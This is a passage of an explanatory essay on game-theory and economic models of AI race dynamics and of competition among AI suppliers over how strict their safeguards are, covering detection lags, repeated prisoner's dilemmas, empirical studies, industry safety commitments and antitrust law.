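In this example, g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, with time in years. Racing makes profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year and pacing at 0.1, so the threshold is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The next table also uses a discount rate of 0.25 and gives values as multiples of the starting annual profit.

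| Effective hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 10.0 | Racing only |
| 0.12 | 6.7 | 5.9 | Either racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.7 | 4.0 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

Below the threshold, either firm can break a pacing arrangement by racing permanently. Its own speed determines how far the frontier is ahead of safety, so its rival can't make the race more dangerous. Its profits are at least as high as they would be if the rival raced too. The firm is therefore guaranteed at least the racing value, which is higher than the pacing value.

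Above the threshold, the threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race forever. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops pacing, a firm that stops ends up with the racing value, which is now lower.

Constant racing becomes unsustainable at a higher threshold, (1 − g)α, or 0.15 here. Suppose a leader is level with safety and its rival always races. If the leader stays level with safety for a short time t, it avoids a hazard of λt but gives up (1 − g)t of capability, which lowers its profits by a proportion of about α(1 − g)t. Slowing down is therefore worth it once λ is greater than (1 − g)α. The rival's effect on profits, β, doesn't change this threshold because the rival races whatever the leader does.

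Between 0.1 and 0.15, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can get it by slowing down alone, so each has to trust the other. This is easier to solve than a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because each firm can respond to what the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar range for two states deciding whether to race towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The range appears when losing control of the AI could harm a state more than losing the race would. The result depends on the size of that harm, which nobody can measure. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing such systems until they are safe.

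Fudenberg and Koh's results are less encouraging than the word "cooperating" in their title suggests. At a hazard of 0.09, just under the threshold, two firms with these numbers would race despite a 59% chance of disaster within ten years, because they count only their own lost profits and value future profits much less than present ones. Pacing can also fail above the threshold if the leader is already so far ahead of safety that waiting for safety to catch up would take too long to be worthwhile.

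### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

Up to this point, each firm sees immediately what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps its new models internal for a fixed time L, and that its rival learns about them only when they are deployed. A firm can therefore race in secret for time L before its rival reacts, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. Both firms race from then on, so the rival never closes the gap, and the firm that broke the arrangement earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

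With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.12, pacing survives only if the lag is at most about 3.2 years. At a hazard of 0.105, the limit is about eight months. Below 0.1, pacing fails no matter how short the lag is, and from 0.15 upwards the danger is great enough that pacing survives any lag. Visibility therefore matters most between these two thresholds, and it matters more as the hazard gets closer to the lower one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

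Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but in the newer model it makes restraint possible. In their model, a team learns how strong its rivals are just before its only decision, while in the newer one a firm learns what its rival has done and can still respond. A supplier deciding whether to keep its filters strict is closer to the newer model, because it makes that decision repeatedly and mostly wants to know whether others are keeping theirs strict.

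### How much one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three laboratories. Each laboratory divides its computing power between research, safety and customers, and finishing earlier gives it a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

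Gan explains the gap by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a decision-maker accepts it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25% a month, just enough to cover the cost of waiting for profits. A racing laboratory requires 8.3%. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the other 7.5 come from the prize.

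That last figure is weaker than it looks. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then set the pull of the prize to produce that result. The 75% is also an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With 25% instead, the prize explains about 44% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main scenario. Both percentages are averages over the two orders in which Gan can remove the two causes.

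In the model, if one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. One supplier's refusals may reduce misuse even less, since a user whom Claude turns away can ask another model the same day.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its research findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. This result doesn't apply to safeguards. Publishing a model's weights may well reduce its developer's lead, but it also gives the model to people who want to remove its refusals.

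### What happens when people and AI models play

These models assume that players choose what is best for them, or at least copy those who do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 online participants play a version of the Safe/Unsafe race in pairs to test how people actually behave.

Each participant ran an imaginary company. A Safe choice moved it one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

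Both preregistered predictions failed. People in the 90% group did not play Unsafe any less than those in the 60% group, and a separate test of their willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The interesting results came from exploratory analysis, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

The rival's last move had the clearest influence on what a participant did next. When the two were level and the participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80%. If both had just played Safe, each step a participant was behind also raised their odds of switching to Unsafe by about a third.

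The evidence for that second effect is thin. It only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it failed when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. It also did not hold for people who had just played Unsafe themselves. Only winners could suffer the setback, so someone who expected to lose earned more from Unsafe at no risk. What looks like fear of falling behind may therefore partly be a choice to earn more.

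A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), compared 420 records of seven language models playing the same game with 340 records from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

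People and models had similar averages, but individual people varied widely, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the researchers described the executive it was playing as fond of risk, it instead played Unsafe more often when it was leading.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well have done better, but these results are still a poor guide to how a company's executives, or an AI system advising them, would handle a real decision about safeguards.

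### What carries over to safeguards

The table compares the main models with competition over the safeguards on hosted models.

| Model | What each player chooses | Is there a prize for finishing? | Do moves accumulate? | Where risk arises | What rivals see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A safety level, once | Yes | No, there is one move | In the winner's AI; everyone suffers | Nothing, or capabilities, depending on the version |
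| Han and colleagues | Safe or Unsafe, each round | Yes, plus a benefit each round | Yes | Mainly for the Unsafe player | The last move |
| Stafford and colleagues | When to deploy, and how powerful a version | Yes | Yes, knowledge grows | In deployment; both suffer | Each other's knowledge |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, at every moment | No, profits flow continuously | Yes | In the leader's distance above safety; both suffer | Everything, at once or after a lag |
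| Gan | A fixed share of computing for research | Yes | Yes | In every laboratory's progress; all suffer | Nothing they can react to later |
| Safeguards on hosted models | How much a finished model will do, at any time | Usually not | Very little | In misuse, mostly harming outsiders | Often only what testing reveals |

Of the features of AI race models, dependence on rivals applies best to competition over safeguards. All the models include it, and it was the strongest pattern in the human experiment. If anything, it should be stronger for safeguards, because a supplier can match a rival's looser filter so quickly.

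Visibility is valuable here too, though in a different way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats keeps its lead permanently. A supplier that secretly loosens a filter has an advantage mainly until its rivals notice and follow, although some of the customers it gains may stay. A given delay before rivals notice is therefore worth less to the supplier, but the delay could be much longer, particularly when the change is in a classified contract.

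Visibility also has a drawback that the equations for pacing leave out. The participants who saw a rival play Unsafe tended to do the same, and suppliers who see a competitor relax its refusals may copy it. Visibility helps only if each supplier expects to lose by being the first to relax.

The only reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model is the risk of a shared disaster, in which both AI companies would lose everything. This is a poor fit for most misuse of existing models. When somebody uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner, neither company loses much. For most kinds of misuse, the effective hazard to the suppliers is therefore close to zero, far below the threshold for pacing. Fear of a government response could raise it, but a penalty on only the careless supplier works more like the personal setback in Han's race. A scandal that led to restrictions on the whole industry would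 be closer to a shared disaster.

Competition to loosen safeguards usually has no finish line. A company that loosens a filter may gain customers one month and lose them the next, so results from race models that assume a single prize don't apply. Large contracts are a partial exception. For example, the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic briefly gave AI suppliers a deadline and something like a prize.

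Suppliers can restore stricter filters on a hosted model after loosening them, which makes it possible to repair an agreement after somebody breaks it. In the race models, by contrast, capability never falls, so cautious players can do no more than stop and wait. Loosening is irreversible when a developer publishes a model's weights, but even then the developer gains no lasting lead of the kind in the race models, because its rivals can download the same weights.

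A better model of competition over safeguards would have no finish line, and would let companies either loosen or tighten their safeguards while customers compare what they offer. Economists' models of product competition already have most of those features.

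## A game in which firms choose how permissive to be

Competition over safeguards more closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma that two suppliers play every week, with no finish line, than the contest between teams in capability-race models. A test scenario from Cobben and colleagues describes one round of such a game. The heads of trust and safety at two fictional companies, OrionAI and NovaMind, negotiate an informal joint standard for preventing abuse. Each must then decide whether to enforce strict identity checks and usage limits or quietly loosen them. If only one company loosens them, it gains customers and benefits from its rival's strictness, which still holds back many bad actors.

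An OpenAI model wrote this scenario to fit payoffs in the order T > R > P > S, so it isn't evidence that real suppliers face that order. Cobben and colleagues used it and 489 other prisoner's dilemmas to see what AI models would advise. When 15 models each played against themselves, both sides chose restraint in 47% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time. Adding a trusted mediator to the prompt raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the benchmark's games. But the mediator told the model which action to take, so much of the gain may come from models following advice.

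The benchmark covers only single encounters, in which neither company can respond to what the other did. Real suppliers of hosted models face the same rivals repeatedly, which can be enough to keep them strict.

### How long a secret loosening can last

Suppose the two suppliers choose Strict or Loose every week. The payoffs are still T for loosening alone, R when both are strict, P when both are loose and S for staying strict alone. Each supplier values next week's profit at δ times this week's, where δ is slightly below 1. A profit of x every week forever is then worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x / (1 − δ).

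Both companies start strict. Each stays strict until it discovers that the other has loosened, then loosens permanently. Discovery takes L weeks, the detection lag.

If both stay strict, each company's profits are worth

R / (1 − δ).

A company that secretly loosens earns T for L weeks and P from then on. The first L weeks account for a share 1 − δ^L of the total weight on all future weeks, and the rest account for δ^L, so loosening is worth

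(T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L) / (1 − δ).

Staying strict pays at least as well when

R ≥ T − δ^L(T − P),

which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

A company gains T − R each week by cheating, and its weekly profit falls by T − P once its rival responds. A longer lag makes δ^L smaller, so restraint becomes harder to sustain.

The table applies the formula with R = 3 and S = 0. All the payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real suppliers. A weekly δ of 0.99 means a company values a dollar of profit a year from now at about 59 cents. That is impatient for a large company, but perhaps reasonable in a market where a product can be out of date within months. The last column uses a δ of 0.998, which represents a more patient company that values the same dollar at about 90 cents.

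| Situation | T | P | (T − R) / (T − P) | Longest lag, δ = 0.99 | Longest lag, δ = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition for customers | 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 40 weeks | 202 weeks |
| Companies lose little when both loosen | 5 | 2.8 | 0.91 | 9 weeks | 47 weeks |
| One very large contract | 20 | 2 | 0.94 | 5 weeks | 28 weeks |

In the first case, restraint is fairly robust. A company that loosens in secret earns an extra 2 a week, but once its rival notices, it loses 1 a week forever compared with joint restraint. Even if the rival takes 40 weeks to notice, cheating is slightly unprofitable. A rival should notice a broad loosening of a public chatbot's filters much sooner, because anyone can send it test prompts.

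In the second case, cheating is no more profitable than before, but retaliation is a weaker threat. Loosening together lowers each company's payoff by only 0.2 a week, so even a rival's permanent retaliation does them little harm. Payoffs look like this when strangers bear nearly all the harm from misuse. If P rises to 3, loosening together doesn't lower the companies' payoffs at all, and they can't sustain restraint even if each sees the other's every move immediately.

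The third case instead raises the temptation to loosen safeguards. The winner of a contract earns 17 a week on top of ordinary profits, so restraint holds only if a rival would notice within five weeks. Even that is optimistic, because a signed contract keeps paying after rivals find out. If a two-year contract is discovered on the first day, the effect is still similar to a lag of up to 104 weeks. Even the more patient companies in the last column could not sustain restraint with a lag that long.

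### When the companies would rather take turns

The large contract also changes what the two companies would agree to if they could. If both are strict, they earn a combined 6 a week. If one is loose and the other strict, they earn a combined 20. By taking turns being the loose one, they would average about 10 a week each, more than three times the 3 each would earn if both stayed strict.

This arrangement could also last. The company whose turn it is to be strict could loosen too and earn 2 that week instead of nothing, but it would risk losing its future turns to earn 20. Two suppliers might, for example, take turns bidding for large contracts that require loose terms. Economists call this bid rotation, and competition authorities treat it as collusion when companies agree to it.

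Taking turns being permissive gives the firms a higher total payoff than joint restraint whenever T + S is greater than 2R, which here means any T above 6. None of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas in the benchmark has payoffs like these, so mutual restraint is the best joint result in all of them. It may not be the best joint result for suppliers competing over a large contract. They could cooperate by taking turns, and a person looking for a permissive model would always find one.

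### Retaliation and mistakes

Permanent retaliation is a strong threat but a rather unrealistic one, because two companies that both prefer restraint would presumably try to return to it. If they go back to being strict after 26 weeks of mutual loosening, the longest tolerable lag in the ordinary case with δ = 0.99 falls from 40 weeks to 10. Forgiveness limits the damage from a broken arrangement, but it also weakens the deterrent against breaking it.

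A company also has to work out why its rival is refusing fewer requests. The rival may have lowered its standards, built a more precise filter, or followed a government's instruction to change something. When Anthropic changed its biology filter in August, outsiders could not tell whether it had lowered its standards or made the filter more precise. A company that retaliated against every drop in refusals would sometimes punish a real improvement.

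The formula can include such mistakes. Suppose that in any week there is a probability q that one company wrongly concludes the other has cheated, and both then loosen permanently. Restraint now lasts to the next week only with probability 1 − q, so δ(1 − q) replaces δ in the formula. With q at 1%, a mistake would end restraint after about two years on average, and the longest tolerable lag in the ordinary case would fall from 40 weeks to 20. A company that reacts to weaker evidence will catch real cheating sooner but will also make more mistakes.

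### What a large buyer can do

The payoffs so far have been fixed, which is roughly true when millions of customers each make small decisions, but a large buyer can change them.

A buyer can raise T by offering more to whichever supplier loosens first. How much it must offer depends heavily on how long the terms stay secret. In the ordinary case with δ = 0.99, if a rival would find out within four weeks, the buyer has to make being the only supplier to loosen worth more than 27 a week, or nine times what a strict company earns. If the terms stay secret for half a year, anything above about 6.3 a week is enough. A buyer that insists on confidential contracts therefore gets looser safeguards for less money, even if it wants the secrecy for other reasons.

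A buyer can also lower S, the payoff for being the only strict supplier. S doesn't appear in the formula because a company that trusts its rival to stay strict doesn't expect to receive it. S matters once that trust weakens. If a company believes its rival has already loosened, it compares S with P. With S at 0 and P at 2, the company gets 2 less per week by staying strict than by loosening. If the buyer adds a penalty that lowers S to −10, the difference grows to 12.

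The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic resembles a cut in S more than the large-contract case, because Anthropic expected to lose far more than the contract. Even before any supplier has given way, a buyer can tell each company that the others have agreed. A company that can't check this may loosen its safeguards for fear of being the last to do so.

### Harm depends on the most permissive capable supplier

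The game's payoffs include only the companies' profits, which depend heavily on whether one company loosens its safeguards or both do. But the public can be almost as badly off when just one does, because someone determined to misuse a model needs only one willing supplier.

A determined user is limited only by the safeguards of the most permissive supplier whose model is good enough for the task. Adding safeguards to a model that is already stricter doesn't change what that user can do. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. If each of five capable suppliers had a 90% chance of staying strict for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so would be about 59%.

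More suppliers also make cheating more tempting, because each has less income to lose if all of them loosen and more of its rivals' customers to win by loosening alone. Suppose the market is the same size as in the ordinary case, worth 6 a week in total when every supplier is strict and 4 when all are loose, but is split among five suppliers instead of two. Each then earns 1.2 a week when all are strict and 0.8 when all are loose. If a supplier that loosens alone can still earn 5, the longest tolerable lag falls from 40 weeks to 9.

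The weakest-link problem is worst for planned misuse by people who will try other models, which probably includes the most serious cases. It matters less for people who give up when their usual chatbot refuses.

For a few months after a major advance, there may be only one capable supplier, whose choice largely decides how much harm is possible. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a developer in that position. The developer has a new model that is good at finding software flaws and must decide how long to supply it only to defenders before releasing it to everyone, including attackers.

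Defenders have more to do than attackers. They must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, release it, and wait for users to install it, which Landolt and colleagues assume takes about nine weeks. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from the published repair. If both sides receive every new model at the same time, both get faster, but the attacker still finishes first. As the models in the simulation advanced from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off.

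Giving defenders early access helped them more than releasing the model to everybody or withholding it from everybody. For Mythos Preview, the developer's best choice was a head start of 24 weeks, but that number depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. It assumes two software flaws, and with only one the best head start is about 12 weeks. The models' abilities are estimates from GPT-5.1 playing five different security experts, and the researchers chose how heavily to penalize delay from a range in which a temporary head start would be best. The finding that some head start is best is more robust, since it held in 80% to 95% of simulations with varied ability estimates.

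The developer in this model has no rivals. In the real case, the open-weight GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Mythos Preview, so attackers could have had a comparable model before a 24-week head start ended. A developer that expects this gains nothing from withholding its own model once attackers have a comparable one. It may release even sooner, because losing customers to rivals raises the cost of each week's delay, and in the model a higher cost shortens the head start.

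### Customers who want different things

A single value of T also assumes that customers as a whole prefer looser models, but some prefer stricter ones. Suppose a company that loosens alone gains 2 a week from users tired of refusals but loses 2.5 from schools, banks and other cautious buyers. Its profit falls from 3 to 2.5, so T is below R and neither company wants to loosen first. But if it can sell the looser version only to the people who want it, it keeps the cautious buyers too, and loosening alone becomes profitable again. Vetted access can therefore reduce misuse of a public model and still make loosening more profitable.

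Social media companies have faced a similar mix of customers for years. In *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023) model platforms that compete through their rules on what users may post. Each user has a position on a line, such as the political spectrum, and likes posts within some range of that position. Users stay on a platform if enough of what they see is within that range. A platform chooses which stretch of the line to allow and bans everyone who posts outside it.

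A strict platform can be very vulnerable or almost completely safe, depending on the population. In one example, it keeps nearly everybody by banning a small group whose posts would drive some other members away. The banned users join a new platform with no rules. The people closest to them in taste like everything they see there, so they follow. Then the people closest in taste to those members do the same, and this continues until the strict platform has lost almost all its members. Its best defence would have been to allow everyone from the start, even though it would lose the members who can't stand the small group.

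In the other example, most users are near the middle and mainly want to see posts from people like themselves. None of them will be the first to move to a platform full of outsiders, so the established platform can ban people at either extreme without losing anyone else.

Both results depend on users caring who else is there. Chatbot users don't see each other's conversations, so when one customer leaves an AI supplier after a refusal, the others have no new reason to follow. A looser newcomer therefore shouldn't be able to draw away all of a strict rival's customers in the same way. But a strict AI supplier also lacks the protection of the second example, because its satisfied customers don't give one another a reason to stay. The comparison suggests only that the number of customers a strict supplier loses depends on how many want what it refuses and how close their next-best option is.

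According to research that Dwork and colleagues cite, people banned from Twitter moved to the looser platform Gab, where they became more active and more toxic. Communities removed from Reddit and YouTube, however, seem to have shrunk overall. Similarly, some of the people a strict supplier turns away will find a looser one, and others will apparently stop looking.

### When competition makes products safer

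In the safeguard game, competition weakens safety because customers want the product with looser safeguards and outsiders suffer the harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which the companies themselves bear the losses from accidents. One developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training to make such accidents rarer.

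An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can gain partly by taking sales from its rivals. Each agency counts its whole gain when it decides how much to spend, whereas agencies maximising their joint profit would leave out the part they take from each other. In Tsoy's formulas, when two agencies offer moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each values a cut in its accident costs about 1.3 times as highly as the agencies would if they acted together. With five agencies, the figure is 2.3.

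More competition doesn't always produce more safety. Adding competitors also shrinks each agency's sales, so each may spend less than it would in a less crowded market, even though it spends more than the agencies would choose as a group. The developer may spend too little because its safety work benefits every agency and it can't charge them for the full value.

The result also depends on what Tsoy means by safety. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. That fits making a filter more precise, but not making the same filter stricter, which customers notice as over-refusal. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. Competition should therefore encourage suppliers to prevent mistakes that embarrass their business customers, but the model gives much less reason to expect it to encourage safeguards that protect other people from those customers.

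A company may also rely on the next company in the chain to make a system safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general-purpose developer that builds an AI system with some level of safety and a specialist that then adapts it and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises with the system's final level of safety. Each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

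With an even split of revenue and no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can now do nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement alone. Complying is still slightly better for the specialist than leaving the market, so it raises safety to exactly 0.49 and stops. The rule makes the product a little less safe, raises the developer's profit from 0.19 to 0.25, and cuts the specialist's from 0.19 to almost nothing.

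If the regulator sets requirements for both companies, say 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, the product becomes twice as safe as it was without regulation, and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The companies couldn't have reached this outcome by agreement alone, because the specialist would have cut its effort once the developer had done its part. Laufer and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma that regulation can solve by giving each company a reason to trust the other.

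Both companies gain only because buyers in this model pay more for a safer product. If buyers pay more for a looser one, a requirement on both companies could still prevent harm, but the companies would have less reason to welcome it. It is also uncertain whether weak rules backfire. Tsoy finds that they do not, and attributes the difference to the simplified costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and its lack of direct competition among specialists. The result is still a useful warning about rules that apply only to businesses that build on an AI model. A developer could treat a modest filtering requirement for companion apps as a reason to relax the refusals in the underlying AI model.

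### Vehicle inspectors who passed more cars

Nobody has measured how AI suppliers' safeguards change as competition increases, but economists have measured something similar among vehicle inspectors. Customers who take their cars to a garage for a pollution test want to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less.

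On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for differences between the cars and neighbourhoods. Since only 7% of cars failed, that increase means about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. Each extra competitor had a smaller effect than the last, but the effect persisted up to the sixth.

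Garages had a reason to be lenient, because customers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth far more than the test. Bennett and colleagues also checked whether areas with more garages had healthier cars or more skilful cheats. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient when more garages were nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. The effect was larger for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. These comparisons make customer pressure a convincing explanation, although the researchers could not randomly assign competitors to garages.

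New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, which fits the game well. A new firm has few regular customers, so it loses little if every firm becomes lenient and can gain a lot by attracting its rivals' customers. xAI was in a similar position when it launched Grok.

AI suppliers may face less pressure to be permissive than car inspection facilities, because they can also win customers on price and ability, and customers choose a chatbot for many reasons besides whether it refuses, whereas a driver at an inspection mainly wants a pass. But the pressure could instead be stronger, because an AI supplier that loosens its own usage policy often breaks no law and faces no inspector. Passing a failing car was illegal, and New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, after which 66 facilities lost their licences and 109 had them suspended.

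Competition doesn't necessarily have this effect. The economist Thanassoulis shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction in the people who would carry it out. AI suppliers have some room to specialise, for instance in products for schools or hospitals, where customers are paying partly for caution. OpenAI staff's objections to its adult mode may be an example of such an emotional reaction. Staff are less likely to react that way to a small change in a filter's sensitivity, because they will never meet the people it harms.

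## Commitments and laws that could keep safeguards in place

Most promises to keep safeguards on AI models carry no penalty comparable to losing a licence, which New York State could impose on garages that passed cars that should have failed. Many promises only require a process, such as testing or reporting, without setting a minimum level of safeguards. Some competitors also never sign, and they can take customers from those that do.

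The repeated game between two suppliers can be used to calculate how large a penalty has to be. A company that loosens its safeguards while its rival stays strict earns an extra T − R each week. A fine removes that temptation if the fine multiplied by the weekly chance of being caught is at least T − R. In the ordinary case, the extra profit was 2 a week. If a regulator had a 10% chance of catching a breach in any week, the fine would have to be at least 20, nearly seven weeks of a strict company's profit. With one very large contract at stake, it would have to be at least 170, more than a year's profit.

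### Red lines from companies and their employees

A company can set limits on its own models without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic kept to its limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare despite the large losses it could expect. But a company can also rewrite its own limits, and they don't bind its rivals, so the Pentagon had a new supplier, OpenAI, within hours.

In late February 2026, employees of two rivals, Google and OpenAI, tried to prevent this by signing an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. They argued that the Pentagon was counting on each company to fear that the other would give in, and that this could work only while the companies didn't know where the others stood. The game supports their reasoning, since believable news that a rival is still refusing can keep both suppliers refusing.

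The letter could not provide that assurance, because its signers could not commit their employers. It may still have had some influence, since OpenAI says its own contract excludes similar uses. Skilled staff are hard to replace, and their objections helped stop ChatGPT's adult mode a few weeks later. But employees can only resist changes they hear about, and few of them see the terms of a classified contract.

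### Joint declarations from Seoul to Paris

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later, but METR's comparison lists only 12 with a published policy, so some signers apparently never produced one. Each company chose its own limits, so some could later add marginal-risk clauses.

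President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that monitoring, and an independent committee of the board oversees the work. An auditor could catch a company that had quietly fallen below its own standard, but a company with a low standard could pass every layer.

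Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The White House has since given companies until 31 December to hire their auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Those standards could become the accord's first real floor if they cover what models will do for users, and not only how companies monitor them.

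The Paris Call of 9 November, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted, is the only one of these declarations to address safeguard removal directly. In its text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers "acknowledge the risk" of people removing or getting round safeguards, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight models, but they don't promise any specific action. Their firmer promises are to build ways of shutting down models under their control and to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate".

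The signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If those findings include how well safeguards hold up, rivals could notice sooner when a signer loosens them. Hugging Face's signature is also useful because the site hosts thousands of uncensored models, but nothing in the text requires it to act against them.

| | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Paris Call |
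|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for safeguards | Each company sets its own | None so far | Whatever national authorities require |
| Formal penalty | None | None | None |
| Who is missing | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others | Microsoft, Mistral and all Chinese developers | Google, Meta, xAI, all Chinese developers, and the US and Chinese governments |

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement, which is true of all three commitments. A supplier that secretly loosened a filter would keep whatever it earned by doing so. The White House could punish a signer informally, as Anthropic has experienced, but it can't be relied on to protect models' refusals because the Defense Department has asked for fewer of them.

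### The antitrust problem

Suppliers could try to solve the prisoner's dilemma by signing a binding contract to keep refusing certain requests. In the United States, such a contract could violate antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Each supplier may choose strict safeguards independently, and may even copy a rival's, but if suppliers agree to be strict, customers lose the chance to find one that would have accepted their request. A customer who proves an illegal agreement can recover three times the damages.

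An agreement between competitors can break US antitrust law even if it is meant to protect the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said this protected patients. The dentists also lost. Their agreement looks worryingly similar to a pact among AI suppliers to decline certain requests.

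The pact's chances of surviving an antitrust challenge would depend heavily on what it prohibits. Courts often weigh the benefits of an industry safety standard against its effects on competition, and few judges would see much value in competition to help people make biological weapons. A pact against erotica or lawful military uses would be much harder to defend.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat the companies' public support for slower development as evidence of an illegal agreement. The case concerns the pace of development, not models' refusals. Similar public statements also seem weak evidence of an agreement, since executives can reach the same opinion separately. Even so,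 a company's lawyers may now advise against any joint announcement about safeguards.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They evidently considered some kinds of talks worth the legal risk, though the accord gives them no obvious protection.

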